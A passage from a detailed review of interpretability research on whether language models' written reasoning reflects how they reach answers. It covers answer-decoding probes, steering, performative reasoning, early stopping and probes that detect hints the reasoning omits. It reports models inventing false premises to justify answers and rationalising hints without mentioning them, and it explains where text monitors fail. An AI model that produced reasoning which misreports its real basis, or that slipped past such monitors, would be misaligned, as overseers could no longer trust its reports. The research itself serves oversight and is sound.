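| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.688 (−0.2) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.878 (+24.2) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.707 (+3.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.690 (+10.8) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) |
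| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.778 (+10.2) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) |

Most of the scores are above 0.9. They are lowest on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps most on average. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out those answers while writing. But answers are not consistently harder to decode where reasoning helps more. Reasoning helps almost as much on sports (9.4 points on average) as on logical deduction (9.7), yet sports answers are much easier to decode. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning and also has the most decodable answers.

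In another test, they took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sports answers, even though the probe had decoded sports answers with an AUROC of 0.956. Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its logical deduction answers, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.690. So the probe's score doesn't reliably show whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. When the score is low, the model may still hold the answer in a form the probe misses, or compute it only when it has to give it.

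### Pushing the answer the other way

A direction that predicts the answer might have no effect on it. To find out, Cox and colleagues steered the models, adding a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token the model generated:

new x = x + αw

With α = −2, the point (1.5, 2) from the example moves to (−2.5, 2), and its score falls from 0.6 to about −0.78. The researchers used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. Most of these sweeps ended early because the models stopped giving readable answers.

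A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a model reduced to guessing between two options would change about half its answers. The control was therefore a push of the same length in a random direction at right angles to w, such as (0, 2) in the example. For every model and task, pushing along w changed more answers than the random push did. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less. The abstract of an earlier version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported that over 50% of answers changed, while the current abstract says only that steering "often flips model answers".

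The steered models also wrote different reasoning. Asked whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible, one wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. In other traces, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that same claim implausible.

The first of two rival explanations that Cox and colleagues consider is that steering broke the models' reasoning. They reply that steering in random directions would then have worked about as well, and that inventing a premise to support the wrong answer takes intact reasoning. The first reply is strong, but the second covers only a minority of cases. They re-checked a random sample of 200 steered traces. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, had originally labeled 47 of these as having an invented premise and 40 as having true premises but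 a conclusion that didn't follow. It had labeled another 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks a lot like broken reasoning.

The other rival explanation is that steering changed the model's written reasoning, which then changed the answer. In that case, w might represent something about the reasoning rather than the answer itself. Against this, Cox and colleagues point to the non sequiturs, where the written premises stayed correct but the answer still changed.

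They also added w at the tokens where the model states its answer, which weakens this reply. Pushing the model directly towards the word "no" at the end of a sound argument would produce exactly the limes example. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final-answer phrase. Until someone does that, the steering results show that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model normally carries an early answer through its reasoning in this way.

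### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which, unlike these five models, was trained to reason at length. The probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms but did considerably worse on the other tasks. Steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. They suggest that in reasoning models, the written reasoning does more to determine the answer.

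Other reasoning models behave differently. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes just before the first reasoning token to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The researchers then steered the models using the difference between the mean activations for the two decisions. At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered toward or away from a tool call. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

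In one example, a user asks to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally responds that it can't play music. When steered, it writes a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then does so.

Training to reason therefore doesn't rule out an early decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering experiments because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. They think such models need a different steering technique, so the weak steering result for GPT-OSS 20B may partly reflect the method. However, some tool decisions are easy to predict from the prompt, such as when the list of available tools is empty.

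### Arithmetic, where the answer forms on the page

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found the opposite pattern. They gave models small chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, along with three worked examples showing how to lay out the solution. The model writes out the equations, finds B = 5, substitutes it, and ends with A = 6.

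For each variable they trained a separate probe at every token and every layer to name the variable's value, a single digit. Each probe had 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. No sum from the training set reappeared in the test set, so a probe could not score well by learning that "2 + 3" goes with 5. These are the best accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Variable | Before the reasoning (%) | During the reasoning (%) |
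|---|---|---|
| Given directly, as in B = 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Needs one calculation | 50.5 | 100 |
| Needs two calculations | 17.9 | 100 |
| Needs three calculations | 18.1 | 100 |
| Not needed for the answer | 43.7 | 23.7 |

The first row shows that the probes can find a value before the reasoning when the model already has one. Across nine models, the probes' accuracy on final answers that needed two calculations was between 17.8% and 26% before the reasoning and at least 93% during it. In the three-step problems, the values became decodable in the order the model wrote them.

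Kudo and colleagues then tested which activations the answer depended on. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on a second problem, saved its activations, and pasted them into the run on the first problem, one equation and four layers at a time. They left the text unchanged. If the model gave the second problem's answer, the pasted activations had determined it. Pasting into the written reasoning often had this effect, but pasting into the problem statement rarely did. The 5 the model wrote in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the "B = 5" it had just written and hardly at all on the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model seems to have copied the result it had written instead of adding again.

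They conclude that the reasoning is faithful, at least in this controlled setting. The experiments show that the answer depended on the written steps, but the models were copying a fixed layout, which left little room for misreporting. The steps were also less necessary than the near-perfect scores suggest, since Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the problems when the worked examples showed only the answer. With those examples, the best probe applied before the answer predicted the value of A correctly only 40.8% of the time, so the model apparently did much of the calculation when it produced the number.

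### What separates the two patterns

Kudo and colleagues suggest that many of the yes-or-no questions need only factual or common knowledge, whereas arithmetic needs several steps in a row. Other evidence mostly supports this. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and asked for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time from the question alone, 27% after three steps, and 56% after the full chain. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports post-hoc reasoning on multiple-choice questions in three model families, but less of it on step-by-step mathematics.

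Whether a model can work out an answer before writing its reasoning depends on more than the number of steps. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B answers a question that requires working out a country and then its capital. A lens, which converts intermediate activations into words, ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model writes "Australia". Chaining two memorised facts without writing out the steps seems easier than chaining two sums that way.

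The two experiments also use different standards. A yes-or-no probe does well if it detects a tendency toward one answer, but the arithmetic probe has to predict the exact digit, and Kudo and colleagues counted a value as found only above 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probe predicted the one-step value correctly 67.4% of the time before any reasoning, which is below their threshold but far better than guessing among ten digits.

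The form of the answer also affects how well it can be decoded early. When Cox and colleagues converted their directions into words, they got a lot of noise but also "impossible", "incompatible" and "unacceptable". A single concept like this can apply to every question in a yes-or-no task, but not in an ordinary exam, where the right option might be a date in one question and an enzyme in the next.

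That may be why Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found no early signal of the answer on MMLU, a large set of exam questions that rely heavily on recall. At the end of the prompt, their probe picked the model's eventual option 26.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. When they planted an artificial code for the option at a tenth of full strength, the probe recovered it 88% of the time, so it could detect some signals. But a model might store information about each option somewhere other than the end of the prompt. The work on multiple-choice questions in three model families found a signal for whether an option is correct at the end of that option's own text.

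### A predictable answer may not be settled

If a probe can decode the final answer before the reasoning is written, the answer is predictable, but the model may not have computed it yet. For the right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a probe trained on enough geometry questions could learn that prompts with those numbers have the answer 30, and predict it before the model has worked it out. Similarly, a probe could predict the answer from the word "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima.

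One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.631. Probes on the activations did not do significantly better through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at its end. Without the baseline, the early scores of 0.64 to 0.68 might have been mistaken for weak signs of an early decision.

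Even a real internal lean can leave the outcome open. Suppose a model leans towards yes on half its questions and towards no on the other half, and each time ends up following its lean with a probability of 0.9. A probe that reads the lean perfectly will have an AUROC of 0.9, because

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90

where the second term counts ties as half. Yet on every single question there was a one-in-ten chance that the reasoning would end somewhere else.

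In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer questions about future events without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, this forced answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. They describe the forecasts as largely fixed in advance. However, the model divided its probability among several candidates before it reasoned, and reasoning concentrated that probability on the leading candidate in about two thirds of cases.

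Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer a definition of a settled answer that doesn't rely on a probe. At each token before the answer appears, they compute how strongly the model would favour yes over no if it had to answer there:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The answer counts as settled from the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer, has a magnitude of at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), and never changes sign afterwards. If δ goes 0.5, 2.3, −0.4, 2.6, 3.1 and the model then answers yes, the answer settled at the fourth token. The 2.3 doesn't count because δ then became negative, favouring no.

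They applied this to Qwen3-4B-Instruct on simple sums. When the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, its verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average. The answer had settled about 17 tokens earlier, when more than half the response was already written. When it had to compare two sums, the answer settled almost at the start, about 31 tokens before a verdict at token 37. Some of these early answers were wrong. Under this definition, settling can also only be identified afterward, because the leading answer could still change at a later token.

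A model may settle on an answer before it reasons and still change it if the reasoning is edited. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make the smallest possible edits to models' reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers could be decoded before the reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. The model changed 6% of its answers when three dots replaced its reasoning, and 78% when it was given the edited reasoning. Cox and colleagues call such answers "held defeasibly". The model didn't need its reasoning to reach the answer, but it still took the text into account.

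### A settled answer may have honest reasons

An early answer also doesn't make the written reasons false. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as when a model applies Pythagoras' theorem silently and then writes it down. Zhang and colleagues say that settling on an answer early doesn't prove the later text unfaithful. The steering experiments show that models can invent false premises to justify an answer imposed on them, but not how often they do so for an answer they reached themselves.

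For the Canberra question, a probe that decodes the answer early can't show whether the written reasoning is faithful. If the model first identified Australia internally and used that to reach Canberra, a trace that names Australia correctly describes the steps, although it was written after they happened. If some other cue in the question brought up Canberra directly, the same trace misreports how the model got there. The probe would give the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find the model's internal representation of Australia and check whether changing it changes the answer.

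## Following the answer while the reasoning is written

A probe applied at the end of the prompt takes a single reading, before the model has written anything. Applying the probe repeatedly as the model writes its reasoning shows when the answer becomes decodable from the model's activations, and a reader of the same text can identify when it reveals the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these two points in large reasoning models. On easy questions, the answer was often decodable long before the text revealed it.

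### Three readings of a partial trace

Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Boppana and colleagues gave both models four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They let the model finish, cut its trace at many points, and tried to predict its final answer, whether or not it was correct, from the part before each cut.

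They made this prediction in three ways. An attention probe read the activations. In forced answering, they ended the reasoning at the cut, wrote the start of the answer up to the missing letter, and took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

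The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself, because many MMLU questions are easy enough that a capable monitor could predict R1's answer by working it out. With that ruled out, the monitor's accuracy measures how much the trace has revealed so far rather than how predictable the answer is.

Suppose the trace for the right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm opens with "I need to recall how perimeters work. Let me go through the options." The probe might already give 95% to option A, 30 cm, and a forced answer might also be A, while the monitor can only return N/A. Boppana and colleagues use gaps like this between the monitor and the other two methods to identify performative reasoning.

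### Why the probe pools over tokens

Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces, an ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, predicted the final answer only 31.85% of the time. Guessing would give about 25%, and the attention probe reached 87.98%.

A linear probe has to find the answer at whatever token the cut happens to fall on. That might be a comma in the middle of a side calculation, where the activations mostly serve to produce the next few words. An attention probe looks at every token up to the cut and learns which ones to rely on. In the form given in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), leaving out some refinements, it learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

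weight of token j = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σ exp(q·xᵢ)

score = Σ (weight of token j) × (v·xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j and the sums run over all the tokens so far. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe reads from it. With four options, the probe can use a separate v for each.

Suppose there are three tokens, with q·x equal to 0, 3 and 0, and v·x for option A equal to 0, 4 and −1. The weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, so the score for A is about 3.6. A probe on only the last token would give −1, and a plain average would give 1. As Sarfati and colleagues point out, each activation contains some information about earlier tokens, but in compressed and filtered form, so pooling can recover a signal that no single position keeps.

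This may also explain a puzzling result in Esakkiraja and colleagues' work on tool calls. Their single-token probes could predict the decision before the reasoning began, did noticeably worse about 5% of the way through it, and were nearly perfect by the end. They suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the same pattern would appear if the model's leaning toward one decision stayed constant and was just harder to read at that token.

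A more flexible probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading the model's. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This control is weak, because even a powerful probe could learn nothing from random labels that would help on new questions. Han and colleagues provide better evidence from an attention probe trained on Qwen3-8B and tested on 102 MMLU questions that the model got wrong. The probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so it was evidently reading the model's answer.

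### Scoring the gap

To compare models and question sets, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the probe and the monitor improve over the course of a trace:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, took the difference in slopes in each twentieth of the trace, and averaged.

Suppose position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. If the probe's accuracy stays at 0.9 while the monitor's rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9, the slopes are 0 and 0.7, and the score is 0.7. The added text helps the monitor predict the answer but doesn't help the probe. If both accuracies rise steadily from 0.3 to 0.9, both slopes are 0.6 and the score is 0. The answer then becomes predictable from the model's internals and from the text at the same rate, which Boppana and colleagues call genuine reasoning.

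| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1 but less clear for GPT-OSS, whose score on the hard questions is still more than half its score on the easy ones. The probe could be part of the reason. Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU and applied it unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where it averaged 68% accuracy for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. However, forced answering shows the same pattern without a probe.

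The score measures how the gap changes, not its size. If the probe went from 0.6 to 0.9 while the monitor went from 0.3 to 0.6, the score would be zero, even though the monitor trailed the probe throughout. The score also depends on how readily the monitor guesses. The prompt tells the monitor to prefer N/A to an early guess. If an N/A counts as a miss, a monitor that guessed more readily would start higher, and the score would probably be lower.

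Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four smaller models distilled from it, meaning that they learned from R1's outputs. On MMLU, the probe's average accuracy over the trace rose with size:

| Parameters | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 671B (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 55 | 64 | 72 | 73 | 88 |

For the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to work out an answer that R1 can recall from memory, so this fits the idea that difficulty matters and depends on the model as well as the question. The evidence is somewhat unclear, though, because R1 differs from the distilled models in more than size, and the probes failed at many layers at 14B and 32B, perhaps because training was unstable. The monitor also caught up with the probe faster in R1 than in the smaller models, so although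 the answer was present earliest in R1, it also appeared in the written reasoning with less delay.

### "Wait" and "aha"

Phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" or "oh, I see" may well be performative if the model is already sure of its answer. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Of R1's 522 MMLU traces, 215 met this condition.

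Traces in which the model was confident throughout had 0.020 turning points per step, against 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. This roughly twofold difference suggests that turning points partly reflect real uncertainty.

R1's overall rate of 0.038 turning points per step implies that roughly one in seven came from a trace where the probe was confident from beginning to end. That is too many to support the stronger claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

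The turning points also don't line up reliably with changes in the probe's reading. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability between two steps, and checked whether a turning point occurred within 10 steps. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before jumps. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the size of jump required. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point in the response, but not that it changed its mind when it wrote the word.

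### Does an early answer make the rest a performance?

In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigns option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning starts. R1 then writes that it needs to "recall" the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changes. The reasoning looks like a performance, though the model could also have been checking an answer it favoured.

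Another of their examples shows why checking might be worthwhile. R1 has to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's leading answer is B, and its confidence rises to 90% as the model works through the options. At step 38 the trace brings up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the trace and the probe switch to another answer. Before step 38, the probe's reading would not have distinguished this trace from a performance. The 215 traces are in the confident group partly because their checks didn't change the answer, which nobody could have known in advance.

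Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, accepts part of this point. In its summary of *Reasoning Theater*, it says that continuing to reason while confident may be rational if only accuracy matters, and that "performative" does not imply deception.

One way to test whether the later text affects the answer is to alter it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence and located the sentence that raised its confidence most, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition mathematics, they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and 95% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of its numbers, only 61% of the answers stayed the same.

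They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because in the first condition the model's context still contained the undamaged calculation that had led to its answer. Also, 28% of the answers changed when they altered half the numbers after the boundary, so the later text could still affect the answer, as edited reasoning could in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

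Scalena and colleagues also found that the boundary's position depended more on the model family than on difficulty. It came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. They left out every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which is where one would expect the most performative reasoning. This may explain why their finding seems to contradict that of Boppana and colleagues.

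An early reading may also reflect a likely answer rather than a settled one, as with probes applied before the reasoning starts. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 kinds of task. When the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence, the probe stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then passed 90%. On simpler tasks, the probes found an early signal, which they describe as a coarse "gist" of the answer rather than a precise plan. An early signal on recall questions could be such a gist.

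Han and colleagues tested another possibility, that the probe picks up the option the model is about to mention. On an artificial reasoning task, they looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted that candidate 96.6% of the time. A separate probe for the final answer did so 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

On MMLU, by contrast, an attention probe on Qwen3-8B decoded the final answer much more easily than the next option mentioned, and it could do so even before the model had referred to any option. This makes it unlikely that Boppana and colleagues' results on similar questions reflect only the next few words the model was about to write, though it doesn't show that the model had settled on an answer.

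### What a forced answer measures

Forced answering seems more direct than a probe, since the model itself produces the answer. But it puts the model in a state it would rarely reach on its own, where it must answer immediately, partway through its reasoning.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows how misleading an answer taken partway through the reasoning can be. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct added two numbers correctly on 98 of 100 problems when it answered without reasoning, on 17 when it was interrupted two thirds of the way through its reasoning, and on 95 when it finished reasoning. The model is unlikely to have lost the ability to add and then regained it. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation makes the model more likely to output intermediate results, such as the sum of one column.

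The answer also depends on how the request is worded. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted two reasoning models on mathematics problems and asked for the answer in two different ways at the same point. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers therefore seem to be placeholders that the model gave because it had to answer.

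Some models keep reasoning after they are told to answer. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often continued its reasoning in the answer section after an early cut, while GPT-OSS 20B gave only its answer. Boppana and colleagues' single-letter format prevents this, but they suspect that the unusual prompt still affects the smaller models. In the 14B and 32B distilled models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe's accuracy did not fall.

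A single forced answer also doesn't show how much the model's answers vary. *Thought Anchors* (2025) forces an answer 100 times after each sentence and compares the distributions of answers. Sentences that carry out a calculation shift the distribution most, but earlier sentences may already have made that calculation inevitable, so the method can attribute the answer to the wrong step.

For R1 on MMLU, the probe and forced answering agree despite having different weaknesses, which is good evidence that the eventual answer was available early and that the trace didn't disclose it. These readings can't establish that the remaining text was only for show.

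### Stopping early

If the rest of a trace contributes nothing, cutting it off should cost nothing. Boppana and colleagues tried this by taking the probe's answer as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. This works only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. R1's probes were close to that on both question sets. In their abstract, they report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Goodfire's summary gives these results for a 95% threshold:

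| Model and questions | Tokens saved (%) | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4 | 100.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1 | 98.2 |

The savings are large, but on MMLU the discarded text was worth 3% to 5% of the models' accuracy, so it wasn't all useless.

Other groups get similar savings without a probe for the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence and found that its answer changed in only 32% of queries. The model wrote about 760 tokens after the last change. Simple stopping rules saved about 500 tokens per query, with a 2% drop in accuracy. They couldn't save all 760 because there is no way to know during generation whether the answer will change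 again.

Mo and colleagues looked at which answers early stopping gets wrong. One of their rules stopped the model once 12 forced answers in a row agreed, which saved 32% of the tokens. In 216 cases, it stopped on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of those, the remaining reasoning would have corrected a mistake, even though the answer had looked stable for some time. In only 16 cases, stopping preserved a correct answer that the model would have lost, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong.

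Mo and colleagues got much better results from DEER, a method that stops the reasoning at a natural break if the model is confident in a trial answer. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the best rule based on repeated agreement. Confidence seems to be a better sign than repetition that the reasoning is finished, which supports Boppana and colleagues' use of a calibrated probe.

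### The shape of the curve

A series of probe readings can also contain information that no single reading does. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that the final response would be harmful and the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem would be wrong, in seven reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They call each resulting curve a probe trajectory.

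Here too, a curve of single-token readings was nearly useless, because the readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore combined information across tokens, using a simpler method than attention. The probe converts each token's activations into a shorter list of features and keeps the highest value so far for each feature, so a feature that goes 1, 4, 2 becomes 1, 4, 4. It makes its prediction from these running maxima. Across the models and four kinds of training data, this gave an average AUROC of 0.925 for harmful responses, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone.

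A second classifier then uses the curve's average, trend, fluctuation, and final value. A curve that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 and one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 both average 0.5, but the first suggests a model moving away from a harmful response and the second a model moving towards one.

The most useful features for harmfulness described where the curve settled, while those for mathematical errors described how erratic it was. For mathematical errors, the first 5% of the reasoning was enough for nearly the best performance.

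The shape helped most where the probe was weak, since there was little to gain where it already worked well. For harmfulness, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where a single pooled reading had an AUROC below 0.70, adding the shape raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average.

Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to reverse the probe's scores. On Aegis, a set of safety prompts, the single reading for one Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.307, which is worse than chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.693. The classifier trained on Aegis curves reached 0.933, so the reversal could account for more than half of its gain.

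The hardest test is a harmful response that follows a harmless-looking trace, because the trace gives a text monitor little evidence of harm. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, the single reading and the full curve each caught about 40% of these cases. The curve did slightly better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

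## Detecting a hint that the reasoning does not mention

A probe that decodes the answer early can show when the answer became predictable, but not what led the model to it. Finding that out requires labels with some information about causes. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, got such labels by planting hints. They trained probes to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer, mostly using traces that never mention the hint.

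### From hinted questions to labelled activations

Mirtaheri and Belkin used three open models: Qwen-3-8B with its reasoning mode on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Their questions came from MMLU, AQuA, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint pointing to that option.

The hints resembled three of Young's. A sycophancy hint gave an expert's opinion, a metadata hint put the hinted option in a tag named "correct-choice", and a consistency hint made that option look like the model's own earlier answer, which the user then asked it to explain. With the consistency hint, the user comes close to asking for a rationalisation, and this hint produced more motivated cases than the other two.

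Mirtaheri and Belkin used the two answers to label each case as motivated, aligned or resistant, though a single pair of runs can mislabel a case. They then dropped every trace that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They checked this filter on a subset with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and found that the filter caught nearly all the traces that mentioned the hint. But they didn't apply the filter to traces with consistency hints, so some of those may openly refer to the earlier answer.

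For the remaining traces, they recorded the residual stream just before the model began to write, at the last token of its reasoning, and at points in between. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and type of hint. Three of the question sets supplied 3,200 questions for training and 800 for testing, and ARC-Challenge supplied 800 and 200. No question was used for both training and testing.

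### A probe that learns which differences matter

The main probe was a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method that Belkin helped to develop. It scores a new activation by how similar it is to labelled ones, and it learns which differences between activations should count. The similarity of two activation vectors x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = exp(−(1/L) × √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)))

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart, at a rate set by the constant L. The square matrix M determines how much each direction contributes to the distance. In the first round, M is the identity matrix, so the square root is the ordinary distance between the two vectors.

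Training alternates between two steps. The first fits a prediction

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The algorithm chooses the weights αᵢ to bring the predictions close to the labels, such as 1 for motivated and 0 for aligned, with a penalty for extreme weights. The second step computes the gradient of f at every training example, which is a list of how fast the prediction would change as each number in the activation increased. It then replaces M with

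new M = (1/N) × Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each term in this sum is a table of the products of every pair of entries in the gradient, and N is the number of examples. M has large values for directions that strongly affect the prediction and values near zero for directions that don't.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the prediction rose by 1 for each unit of the first and did not depend on the second. The gradient would be (1, 0) everywhere, so the new M would have a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The points (0, 0) and (3, 4) were 5 apart in the first round but are now 3 apart. With L = 5, their similarity rises from 0.37 to 0.55. The next fit uses these new similarities. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds in all.

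An RFM can learn that intermediate values of some quantity are associated with motivated cases while low and high values are not. A linear probe can't learn this pattern because its score can only rise steadily in one direction.

In practice, the RFM's advantage was modest. At telling motivated from aligned cases, it matched or beat a linear probe in most combinations, most clearly before the reasoning. After the reasoning, the RFM did better on Qwen and Gemma, but the linear probe did better on Llama. Results on other tasks are also mixed. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) compared single-layer probes for detecting hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B. On one benchmark, the RFM was right 91.6% of the time and logistic regression, a standard linear method, 92.8%. On another, the RFM was right 82.0% of the time and logistic regression 71.0%.

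### Three tasks

Mirtaheri and Belkin used these probes for three tasks, which support different conclusions.

| What the probe predicts | When | Cases included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the hint named | During and after the reasoning | All | At the end, above 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, lower for Llama |
| Whether the answer would have differed without the hint | After the reasoning | Motivated and aligned | Beats a GPT-5-nano monitor, narrowly for Llama |
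| Whether the hint will change the answer | Before the reasoning | Motivated, aligned and resistant | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 |

The first task is hint recovery. For Qwen on MMLU with the sycophancy hint, a probe on layer 20 identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy then fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, before rising to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

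High accuracy at the start is unsurprising because the model has just processed the hint in the prompt. At the end, the model is about to give its answer, which in motivated and aligned cases is the hinted option, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since recovery stayed high even when the model rejected the hint. But a model may still represent a hint it has considered and rejected.

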